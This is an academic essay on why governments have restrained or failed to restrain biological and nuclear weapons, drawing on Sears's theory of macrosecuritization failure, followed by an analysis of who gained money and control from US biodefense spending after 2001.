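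Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, learned of the US biological weapons programme in the summer of 1963, while advising the government's arms control agency. He later recalled that an officer at Fort Detrick told him germs were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson decided that their low cost was the best reason for the United States not to want them. The country was rich and already had nuclear weapons, so it could only lose if poorer countries learned to kill on the same scale for much less money.

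In 1967 Meselson helped organize a petition in which about 5,000 scientists asked President Lyndon Johnson to review the policy, but Johnson left it unchanged. Meselson's prospects improved in 1969 because Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, knew him from Harvard and was willing to read his papers. Other events added to the pressure for change. In 1968 a nerve agent from an Army test site had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah. Other governments were criticizing the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review, and Nixon ordered one in May.

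The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep biological weapons. Laird's civilian analysts and a panel of the president's science advisers thought the weapons had little military value. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, which is too slow for most battles. Wind and sunlight make the weapons' effects hard to predict, and an epidemic might spread to the attacker's own side. The United States also did not need germs to deter a germ attack, because it could threaten to retaliate with nuclear weapons. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

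The second argument, made by Meselson, was about proliferation. Continued American research might show other governments that a cheap weapon of mass destruction worked, and how to make it. This argument was about protecting the United States, but Nixon's public statement put more emphasis on protecting the rest of the world. He warned that biological weapons might cause "global epidemics" and said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". An analyst who read only the speech would probably call the renunciation a humanity securitization, but the advice that led to it was mostly about American interests.

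The restraint was real but limited. In February 1970 Nixon extended his renunciation of biological weapons to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army destroyed its stock over the next few years, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. But Nixon kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation, and the Army kept its laboratory for medical defence against germs. In 1975 a Senate committee discovered that CIA officers had kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. Security institutions had stopped making one kind of weapon, but they kept their authority over the subject and control of most of what was left.

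It is debatable whether this was securitization. The government declared no emergency, and officials reviewed defence policy through a fairly ordinary procedure, though in secret. The case qualifies under Floyd's less demanding test, because officials identified a threat, changed what they did, and cited the threat as a reason. It probably doesn't meet the Copenhagen School's definition, unless giving up a weapon without a matching promise from a rival counts as an extraordinary measure.

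### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain had already presented a draft treaty when Nixon announced his decision. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this demand in March 1971. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. According to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, it was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and Kiribati became its 189th member in May 2025.

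The ban depends on purpose. As INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* explains, members may develop, produce or keep germs and toxins only in types and quantities that they can justify by protective or other peaceful uses. The same flask of anthrax would therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory. Satellites are little help in detecting violations because the buildings look ordinary from outside, and even an inspector inside may struggle to tell peaceful work from military work.

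The treaty provides no inspectors, and Zanders, in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*, describes its instruments as rudimentary. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Zanders also points out that members have given up retaliating in kind, so they have to find some other response to a violation. Nixon could accept this easily because the United States had nuclear weapons, but most signatories did not.

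The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. The programme lasted more than six decades in all and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. In 1992 he led the expedition that showed this explanation was false. Few people outside government knew more about the subject, so his mistake illustrates how hard the treaty was to verify.

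Soviet leaders had access to the same biology as Nixon's advisers, and they had nuclear weapons too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had really stopped. A sincere but unverified renunciation could thus fail to reassure a suspicious rival.

Other governments cheated or stayed outside the treaty. The number of countries with offensive programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the treaty had taken effect. Most national programmes in history have had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon, so this peak was less serious than it looks. Nobody knows how many more governments would have started programmes without the treaty.

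Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, who called the Chemical Weapons Convention an "albatross" around the neck of the talks because many Western delegations had taken it as their model. His criticism was reasonable, since a chemical arsenal consists of tons of material that inspectors can count, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from one small sample. But Dando and Whitby think Mahley's later reflections show that a more complex situation inside the American government also contributed to the failure.

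*The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) calls the convention "fundamentally flawed", crippled by compromises that the great powers made for their own security during the Cold War. This seems right about the treaty's ability to stop the Soviet Union. It is less persuasive about the United States, where the Army destroyed its weapons and did not rebuild them.

### What two nuclear treaties restrained

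Governments have restrained nuclear weapons too, mostly in ways that left the largest arsenals alone.

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and over the next few years scientists campaigned against testing because it spread radioactive material around the world. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to war, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three governments could detect such tests from a distance, so they did not need to let inspectors in.

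Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviets offered three, and the two sides left underground testing out of the treaty. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs, President John F. Kennedy promised an active underground testing programme and well-funded weapons laboratories. After the ban, people breathed in much less fallout, which greatly benefited their health, but weapons designers kept working, and most American tests took place after it. France and China did not sign, and both tested bombs in the open air later in the 1960s. Suspicion about testing has outlasted the Cold War. In March 2026, The Loop reported that American accusations of secret Chinese tests were reshaping arms control.

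The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Kennedy had feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers. The treaty recognized the five states that had already tested a bomb as nuclear powers, and every other member promised not to acquire one and accepted international inspection of its civilian reactors. The five promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The world's stock of warheads rose from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986.

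Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty deserves only some of the credit. American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build their own bombs. Sweden and Switzerland seriously debated building them in the 1950s and 1960s, and both decided that the moral, political and security drawbacks outweighed the military value and prestige. They chose restraint without a superpower ordering it, though neither had an arsenal to give up. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

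The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on non-proliferation, which restrained other states rather than themselves. It protected humanity to some extent, since fewer nuclear powers probably means fewer chances of nuclear war, and it also preserved the two superpowers' existing advantage. This overlap between humanity's interests and their own helps explain why such bitter rivals could agree.

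### Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure

In his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears attributed the failure of humanity securitization to rivalry between great powers. He defended the dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023). He died in a fire in Montreal the following March, before he could turn it into a book.

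Sears asked why states so often fail to act against dangers that threaten everyone. He argued that the great powers decide what happens because no world body has both the authority to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and the power to deal with it. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger, one that presents it as a threat to humanity ("humanity securitization") and one that presents it as a threat to the nation ("national securitization"). The great powers may agree to act if the first account prevails within them, but if the second prevails, they fear one another more than the technology.

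He named three conditions that affect which account prevails:

1. **The stability of the distribution of power.** A government that expects a rival to overtake it has more reason to worry about relative strength.
2. **The power and interests of securitizing actors at home.** Generals, scientists and companies compete to persuade the government, and some of them have better access or more to gain.
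3. **The beliefs of political leaders.** A president has to decide which danger frightens him more.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay on AI policy that relies heavily on the dissertation, lists ten cases that Sears considered. It counts four as at least partial successes: biological weapons, nuclear non-proliferation, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests). The other six are the international control of atomic energy, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and AI. Sears studied three in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

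Atomic energy is his example of early promise followed by failure. Many people in Washington at first accepted that the bomb endangered everyone, but the great powers came to see losing an arms race as the more urgent threat. His three conditions fit the events of 1946 quite well. The war had destroyed the old balance of power, and a temporary American monopoly made the new one unstable. Groves and his allies in Congress had more influence than the scientists who wanted international control. Truman was only half persuaded by their case, and Stalin seems never to have considered it seriously.

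By 1972 conditions were more favourable. The superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces, which made the balance between them steadier, and both wanted better relations. Biological weapons had few powerful defenders in Washington apart from the Joint Chiefs, and Nixon thought them close to useless. But in Moscow, officials who wanted the weapons won the argument in secret while Soviet diplomats signed the treaty.

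*Against Aschenbrenner* reports that Sears, in his third case, found that governments had mainly treated AI as a means to national supremacy. He connected this to the growing rivalry between the United States and China. He finished the dissertation weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his evidence predates most of what governments have said and done about AI. The case was also unfinished, unlike the other two, because nobody could yet say whether the great powers would agree on anything.

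Sears presents national and humanity securitization as rivals, and in 1946 they were. The American decision of 1969 fits this less well, because officials reached the policy that was best for humanity by asking what was best for the United States. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, comes close to explaining this. He shares Sears's concern for humanity's survival but argues that policies to protect it will succeed only if states see them as serving their own national security. On this view, advocates of restraint should look for a national reason to adopt it, which is what Meselson found.

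Governments can also invoke humanity to serve national ambitions. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Vuori describes macrosecuritization by a state as a bid for major-power status, because other governments then have to decide whether to respond. Macrosecuritization can also weaken national sovereignty, as international inspection would. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether policies made in humanity's name safeguard it or globalize power. Gromyko's 1946 proposal to abolish all atomic weapons used the language of common danger, but it would have disarmed only the United States. Such language alone therefore doesn't show that a government has put humanity first.

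### Why the bomb was hard to give up

Sears explains why states miss the chance to restrain a technology. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on his argument and examines why states then keep the technology. Its central idea resembles one in Matthew Rendall's *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), which called nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good". People alive now enjoy most of its benefits, while people in the distant future will bear much of the expected harm.

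The 2026 article attributes the bomb's survival to two factors. The first is that people disagreed in the 1940s about how dangerous it was. Some thought it threatened all of humanity and called for world government, while others saw it as a very large bomb. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and industries had organized around nuclear weapons, which made them hard to give up. Scholars of technology use the term *Collingridge dilemma* for the problem that a technology is easiest to control when its effects are hardest to foresee. Walker (2020) lists other names social scientists use for this resistance to change, including entrapment, path dependence and embeddedness.

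The second feature is that nuclear weapons seem to make major war rarer but much worse when it happens. Many people believe fear of nuclear war has prevented another world war, but if deterrence fails, the result could be far worse than a conventional war. The article calls the neglect of such rare disasters the "tragedy of the uncommons".

Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4 percent, which may seem acceptable if the alternative is a greater chance of conventional war. Over a century, the risk is about 63 percent. Every president could make the same reasonable-looking choice until war came, without anyone being unusually selfish or ignorant. Surveys during and after the Cold War found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war quite likely to kill them, but few named it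 as one of their country's biggest problems. They tended to think of it as distant and beyond their control.

The article extends the argument to climate engineering with some confidence. A government that sprayed sulphates into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet cheaply and put off cutting emissions. If a war or pandemic later stopped the spraying, temperatures could rise very fast. As with deterrence, the policy would bring benefits every year but risk a disaster that might happen only once.

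The author is more cautious about AI, saying only that it is "possibly" comparable to nuclear deterrence. Philosophers often treat superintelligent AI as a *transition risk*, which ends once people have learned to make such systems safe, whereas nuclear weapons are a *state risk*, which lasts as long as people have them. The author doubts that the difference is so clear. Making AI systems do what people want might be an open-ended struggle, more like curing every disease than curing polio, and a solution might not last. The danger in any one year could then look small enough to accept, while companies earned more with each advance. This is a conjecture, and the comparison with nuclear deterrence will be much weaker if people find a lasting solution or if the danger arrives suddenly within a few years.

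Biological weapons allow a test of lock-in that nuclear weapons do not. By 1969 the United States had spent more than 25 years on them and had laboratories, staff and an arsenal, yet Nixon gave them up with little resistance outside the armed forces. If lock-in depended only on time and institutions, we would expect more resistance. The 2026 article's second feature explains the difference better, since hardly anyone believed that American biological weapons were keeping the peace.

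Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer another explanation involving time. They point out that believing a warning of human extinction means accepting that humanity's time might run out, and they connect the failure of such warnings to how people think about the future. They also object that existing explanations were improvised for particular cases and that scholars have neglected failed securitizations. Sears corrects at least the second problem by studying such failures.

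### Did framing matter, or was it military value?

Sears's theory is hard to test on the cases he studied in detail. It has three conditions, each of which can be favourable or unfavourable, so there are eight possible combinations, but he has only three main cases. All three conditions were unfavourable in 1946, and all three were favourable in the American half of the 1972 case. We can't tell from these cases which condition mattered most, or whether one could have been enough without the others. The other seven cases help a little, but they range from ozone depletion to the loss of species, and a researcher would have to judge leaders' beliefs in each.

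The outcomes are also open to dispute. Sears defines failure as the lack of a response "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger and ensure the security of humankind". If reducing the danger is enough, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both succeeded. If a response must ensure humanity's security, probably none has succeeded against nuclear weapons, as Uchaev and Kvartalnov conclude. *Against Aschenbrenner* describes the Biological Weapons Convention as a partial success. A critic could equally call it a failure, because one of the two great powers whose agreement made it possible was building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

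Sears's explanation is also somewhat circular. Its deciding condition is a consensus among the great powers, and a treaty between them is itself a form of consensus. To avoid using agreement to explain agreement, a researcher would have to find the consensus in internal records from before negotiations finished. The American decision of 1969 is awkward for this explanation because Nixon acted first, without waiting to find out what Moscow thought.

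A sceptic can explain the same history without any reference to framing. States give up weapons that they don't need and ban activities that they can watch, and they keep everything else. The cases look like this:

| Capability | Military value to the superpowers | Could they check on each other? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs in 1946 | Very high | Only with inspectors in Soviet territory | No agreement |
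| Nuclear tests in the air | Limited, since they could test underground | Yes, from a distance | Banned, and the signatories complied |
| Nuclear tests underground | High | Disputed | Not banned in 1963 |
| Nuclear weapons in other countries | Usually a disadvantage | Partly, through inspections of reactors | Limited spread |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | No | Banned, but the Soviet Union cheated |

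The sceptic's explanation is simpler than Sears's and fits most of the table. It accounts particularly well for the 1963 treaty, in which the line between banned and permitted tests matched what the superpowers could detect. It also fits the response to the ozone hole, which Sears treats as a success for humanity securitization. No army needed the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and industry could replace them at an affordable cost.

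Verification and military value explain restraint least well in the case of biological weapons. The lack of verification can explain why the Soviet Union got away with cheating, but not why the United States disarmed anyway. Military value can explain the American decision only if we first explain why two nuclear superpowers judged the same weapons so differently. The Joint Chiefs also saw some value in them, and the Pacific trials had suggested that germs could work over large areas, so physical facts alone did not make the weapons useless.

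Arguments could therefore have some influence, because officials had to decide what the facts meant. The officer at Fort Detrick thought germ weapons were a bargain because they were so cheap. Meselson agreed that they were cheap but thought this made them a danger to a country that could afford more expensive weapons. Laird's analysts might have reached the same conclusion without Meselson, and the review's records would be better evidence of his influence than his own recollections.

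His argument also depended largely on the unusual position of the United States, which had another way to deter an attack, had more to lose than to gain if biological weapons spread, and faced little opposition at home to giving them up. None of these conditions held for the atomic bomb in 1946 or the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Oppenheimer's committee did argue that atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack, much as Nixon later relied on nuclear weapons to deter a biological one, but it failed to persuade Truman.

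## Who gained money and control from biodefense after 2001?

After Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Army kept a medical laboratory at Fort Detrick for *biodefense*, which covers research, medicines, detection and planning against biological attack. Few people outside the armed forces took much interest in it until the 1990s, when several scientists and a Soviet defector warned that American cities had no protection against a germ attack. In the autumn of 2001 someone killed five people with anthrax, and Congress began spending billions of dollars a year on biodefense. Most of the new money went to a civilian health department.

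### Warnings before the attacks

Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering how bacteria exchange genes, urged diplomats in Geneva in 1970 to ban biological weapons. In the 1990s he pressed American officials to prepare for terrorists who would ignore a ban. His warning became easier to believe in March 1995, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Police then learned that the sect had also tried and failed to make biological weapons.

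Sam Nunn, the senator behind the $200 million for military research on the environment, co-sponsored a 1996 law to train emergency workers in American cities. The Defense Department ran the training at first. *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a study of hospital preparedness, puts the federal spending at tens of millions of dollars a year for about 120 cities.

Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat defector, at first described the Soviet programme only to American intelligence officers. He went public in 1998 and published a memoir the next year. He said the Soviet Union had prepared smallpox as a weapon, although vaccination had eradicated the disease in nature. Unlike Szilard, he profited from his warning, later running companies that won federal biodefense contracts.

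President Bill Clinton took these dangers seriously, partly because he had read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about an engineered virus in New York. In April 1998 he met Lederberg and several other experts at the White House, and in May he announced a plan to stockpile medicines and vaccines for civilians. The government gave the stockpile to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency.

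On 22 and 23 June 2001 the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three other groups held an exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base. Former officials played the National Security Council during a smallpox attack, with Nunn as the president. Within two simulated weeks the disease had spread to 25 states and the vaccine was running out. Critics objected that the organizers had assumed each patient would infect ten others, a high figure compared with past outbreaks. Nunn described the exercise to Congress in July.

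By then the warnings had led to a civilian stockpile and some training, but the Defense Department still had more than half of the federal biodefense budget.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two Democratic senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The notes inside wished death to America and praised Allah. Because of these notes and the recent September 11 attacks, many officials suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq.

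On 10 January 2002 President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion appropriation to counter bioterrorism. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that $1.1 billion of it was for preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. That June the government added $4.6 billion, mostly for medicines, vaccines and the safety of the water supply. In November Congress approved the creation of the Department of Homeland Security.

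The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set aside money to buy drugs and vaccines that had no other customer, and it let officials authorize unapproved products in an emergency. This is close to what the Copenhagen School calls an extraordinary measure, although Congress adopted it through an ordinary law.

The administration persuaded the people who controlled biodefense funding, but the public did not accept everything officials asked for. In December 2002 the administration announced plans to vaccinate some 10 million soldiers, police officers, and health and emergency workers against smallpox. Soldiers had to take the vaccine, but only about 40,000 civilians took it. Hospital staff were not persuaded, because they knew the vaccine had dangerous side effects and nobody had caught smallpox since 1978.

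### Where the money went

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* counts both military and civilian programmes. The American fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2001 ended just before the anthrax letters became known. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
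| Health and Human Services | 324 | 2,980 | 4,035 | 3,704 | 4,148 |
| Defense | 734 | 1,046 | 1,053 | 1,246 | 1,335 |
| Homeland Security and its predecessors | 40 | 85 | 119 | 1,038 | 554 |
| Project BioShield | – | – | – | 885 | 2,469 |
| Others | 229 | 859 | 397 | 333 | 1,003 |
| Total | 1,327 | 4,970 | 5,604 | 7,206 | 9,509 |

Between 2001 and 2003, the Department of Health and Human Services' share of government biodefense spending rose from 24 percent to 72 percent. The Defense Department received more money, but its share fell from 55 percent to 19 percent. About 87 percent of the increase in spending went to Health and Human Services and 7 percent to Defense.

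In April 2004, the White House announced that biodefense investment had grown 17-fold, from $294 million in 2001 to $5.2 billion (White House 2004). That comparison leaves out the Defense Department, the largest spender in 2001. With every department included, investment grew five- to sixfold.

NIAID, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), changed more than any other research agency. Its biodefense budget grew from $42 million in 2001 to $187 million in 2002 and $1,162 million in 2003, according to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). By 2005 it was $1,658 million, or 39 percent of the institute's spending.

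It is not clear that officials meant the increase to last. *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* (Government Executive, 2002) reported that the administration described its $2.4 billion request for biodefense research in fiscal 2003 as "jump-starting" the work. By December 2002 Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, was talking to senior officials about keeping the money. He succeeded, and total federal biodefense spending, excluding BioShield and a one-time payment to the Postal Service, stayed at roughly $6.5 billion a year from 2004 to 2008. This is good evidence for Leicht's point that new programmes acquire defenders, though the defender here was a doctor who ran a civilian institute.

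*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) counts $78.8 billion of civilian biodefense funding between 2001 and the budget proposed for 2014, excluding programmes meant only for soldiers. Health received $51.7 billion of this, Homeland Security $11.6 billion and Defense $9.5 billion. Between 2006 and the 2014 proposal, Health's civilian biodefense budget hardly changed, while Defense's roughly doubled, partly because Defense expanded its work with foreign laboratories.

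It is hard to say which department controlled BioShield's money. Congress put $5.6 billion for the program in the Department of Homeland Security's budget, and that department decided which germs and poisons threatened the nation. But the Department of Health and Human Services chose and bought the medicines, and in 2010 Congress allowed the transfer of the remaining money to that department.

Companies gained as well. Emergent BioSolutions, the only maker of a licensed anthrax vaccine in the United States, depended heavily on sales to the government. Other companies found the business risky. In 2006 officials cancelled BioShield's largest contract, worth $877 million, because VaxGen, a small company, had missed a deadline for its anthrax vaccine.

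Sell and Watson also separated programmes that served only biodefense from those with other uses, such as hospital planning and basic research on infection. The biodefense-only programmes received $13.9 billion of the $78.8 billion. Leaving BioShield aside, Homeland Security and Defense together received about 85 percent of this smaller sum. The health department received most of the $78.8 billion, but spent nearly all of its share on programmes that were also useful for ordinary public health.

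The government used a capable civilian agency with laboratories, grant procedures and thousands of researchers, which people who expect securitization to enrich the armed forces would not have predicted. But the reason for the spending was still national security. The administration had decided to pay for protection against deliberate attack, and NIAID explained that the money would go to NIH, Defense or Homeland Security. The choice between them affected who ran the research and how openly, but not the basic priority. The case is therefore better evidence that security arguments change a government's priorities than that they increase military budgets.

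Biodefense spending jumped only after people had died, so the 2001 attacks probably explain most of the increase. The warnings of the 1990s seem to have influenced how the money was spent, because officials already had a civilian stockpile to enlarge and knew which experts to consult. In November 2001 the health secretary put D. A. Henderson in charge of a new preparedness office. Henderson had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox and had founded the Johns Hopkins centre behind the Dark Winter exercise. Tara O'Toole, who helped to design the exercise, became Homeland Security's head of science in 2009. Several of the people who warned about biological weapons thus gained official power, unlike those who had warned about the atomic bomb in 1939, who lost their influence within a year or so.

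### The microbiologists' complaint

Many other scientists thought the government was paying for the wrong research. On 4 March 2005, *Science* published an open letter from 758 microbiologists to Elias Zerhouni, the director of NIH. The main organizer, Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, had collected signatures from people who received NIH grants or reviewed applications for them.

The signatories argued that NIH was neglecting common diseases in favour of germs that mattered for biodefense but seldom made anyone ill. They called this "a misdirection of NIH priorities and a crisis" for microbiology, as The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005) reported. They also thought NIAID's 2001–02 decision to favour biodefense was undermining peer review, in which scientists judge one another's proposals.

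The letter compared grants in the five years before 2001 with grants since. Grants to study microbes likely to be used as weapons had risen from 33 to 497, while grants to study other disease-causing microbes had fallen from 627 to 457. Grants for harmless microbes that biologists use to study how cells work had fallen from 490 to 289.

Another 77 scientists, who worked at NIH itself, soon joined the criticism, and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers (Miller, *NIH scientists criticize agency*).

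NIAID rejected both the letter's conclusion and its numbers. The second of the two periods the letter compared was eight months shorter than the first. The letter covered only four of the panels that reviewed grants for bacterial physiology, while the number of such panels had grown from 21 to 30. NIAID reported that its total awards in the field had risen.

The first objection does not explain much. At the old rate, the shorter period would have produced about 425 grants for harmless microbes, but the letter's count was 289. The objection about panels is much stronger, because some of the missing grants may have gone through panels outside that count.

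NIAID's other figures also weaken the claim that biodefense took money away from other diseases. Its spending outside biodefense rose by more than half between 2000 and 2005. Some of the biodefense money paid for work on tuberculosis, influenza and food poisoning, because officials had put the germs that cause them on the priority list. Spending on *Salmonella* rose by 270 percent in four years. But the number of research grants outside biodefense fell slightly after 2003, from 3,478 to an expected 3,280 in 2005. NIAID blamed rising costs at a time when its budget had stopped growing.

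Fauci's main defence was that the money had never been available for ordinary microbiology. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reports him saying that if NIH had refused it, other departments would have spent it for similar purposes, without NIH scientists or their usual grant review. The dispute resembles the one between Forman and Kevles about Cold War physics. The microbiologists compared their budget with one Congress might have passed if it had cared only about public health, while Fauci compared it with the budgets actually available.

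Fauci was probably right that the alternative was worse for microbiologists, but this does not address their complaint about priorities. In 2005 NIAID spent almost two-fifths of its budget under a heading that Congress had created because of an attack that killed five people. The complaint about peer review also had some basis. When researchers chose the topic, the usual NIH panels judged biodefense proposals alongside others, but special NIAID panels judged proposals for projects that the institute had announced. In 2004 less than a third of the institute's biodefense budget went to research project grants, compared with about three-fifths of its other spending. Much of the rest of the biodefense budget paid for buildings, research centres and product development.

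### Who may hold a dangerous germ

Until the mid-1990s, American scientists could keep and exchange most dangerous germs with little federal supervision. In 1995 a man with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection, and Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous germs. After the anthrax letters, Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that required laboratories to register any germs and toxins they held from a government list of "select agents", and required the FBI to check everyone who handled them. The laws also barred several groups from access, including people with serious criminal records and citizens of countries that the government accused of sponsoring terrorism.

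The FBI gained authority over who could work in a field of civilian biology. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials were missing, and FBI agents arrested him. A jury acquitted him of most of the charges about plague but convicted him of exporting samples to Tanzania without a licence and of dozens of offences concerning his research contracts, and he went to prison. Some scientists concluded from the case that reporting a problem was dangerous.

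Day-to-day control remained with civilians. The CDC and the Agriculture Department run the select-agent programme, and both have laboratories that the programme regulates. Denigan-Macauley (2017) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified in *High-Containment Laboratories* that the programme was therefore not fully independent. She pointed out that Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because of a similar conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it.

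The programme's origin in a security scare also influenced what its inspectors looked for. They spent much of their time counting vials and reading inventories to guard against theft. Experts told the GAO that these checks did little to prevent theft and took time away from other inspections. The serious incidents of the previous few years had been accidents. A Defense Department laboratory had mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, though nobody fell ill. Balzacq describes this kind of effect in his writing on security tools, which can keep officials working on the danger that first alarmed them.

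Meanwhile the number of laboratories for dangerous germs grew quickly. Between 2001 and 2008 the government spent or requested about $1.9 billion to improve existing ones and build at least 20 more, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Seven of the new laboratories were to operate at the highest safety level, where staff handle germs such as Ebola. NIAID alone paid for two national and nine regional laboratories, most of them on university campuses.

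The government decided to build high-containment laboratories much faster than it decided who should supervise them. In 2009 the GAO found that nobody in the government knew how many of these laboratories the country had, how many it needed, or what combined risk they posed. It recommended making one body responsible for finding out. Eight years later Denigan-Macauley told Congress that no such body existed.

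Security institutions had the most direct control at the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which Homeland Security built at Fort Detrick for about $190 million. Its scientists trace the sources of germs used in crimes and study what an attacker could do. Such assessments of future threats were an important part of "Biodefense for the 21st Century", a directive Bush issued in April 2004 (CIDRAP, *Bush administration catalogs biodefense gains, promises more*, 2004). The Washington Post reported in 2006 that the government planned to run the center largely in secret.

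### Defence that looked like offence

On 4 September 2001, a week before the September 11 attacks, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how dangerous the original might have been. A Pentagon agency had checked whether a small group could set up a germ factory without American intelligence noticing. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to test whether the Army's vaccine worked against an altered form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described.

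Government lawyers considered all three lawful because the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive work. But the convention also bans equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, and critics doubted that building a model bomb counted as defense. Elisa Harris, who had worked on biological weapons policy in Clinton's National Security Council, argued that the United States would object strongly if another country did the same in secret. The government had not mentioned the projects in the annual declarations that the convention's members are supposed to use to reassure one another.

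These projects are good evidence that an agency may study a threat by reproducing part of it. But the government started them before the anthrax letters, so the letters cannot have caused them. Alibek's reports and other intelligence about the Soviet programme are a more likely cause. The work was also small in scale and experimental, and no evidence has emerged that the United States resumed making weapons.

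Homeland Security's new centre reopened the argument. In 2004 the arms control specialists Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel warned that some of its planned work might amount to developing weapons. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, and Spertzel had been deputy commander of the Army's biodefense laboratory. Officials answered that they could not prepare for weapons they did not understand and that lawyers would review every project. They may well have been right, but foreign governments could not see the reviews. A rival would have to judge the centre by its secrecy and the subject of its research, much as Alibek and his colleagues had judged Fort Detrick.

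Inspections might have offered some reassurance, but the Bush administration rejected the inspection protocol in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and could expose companies' trade secrets and American biodefense work. The last reason is awkward for anyone who sees biodefense as a form of restraint, because the government was protecting its defensive programme from inspections that might have shown the programme was defensive. That December, after the anthrax letters, American diplomats tried to end the negotiators' mandate.

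In 2001 the government spent 3 percent of its biodefense money on preventing others from acquiring biological weapons, for example by finding peaceful jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists. Over the years to 2008 the share averaged less than 2 percent, because spending on prevention grew much more slowly than spending on research and medicines.

### The suspect from Fort Detrick

In its search for whoever sent the anthrax letters, the FBI first concentrated on Steven Hatfill, a doctor who had worked at the Army's biodefense laboratory. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million. By then investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had helped to develop anthrax vaccines at the same laboratory. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him.

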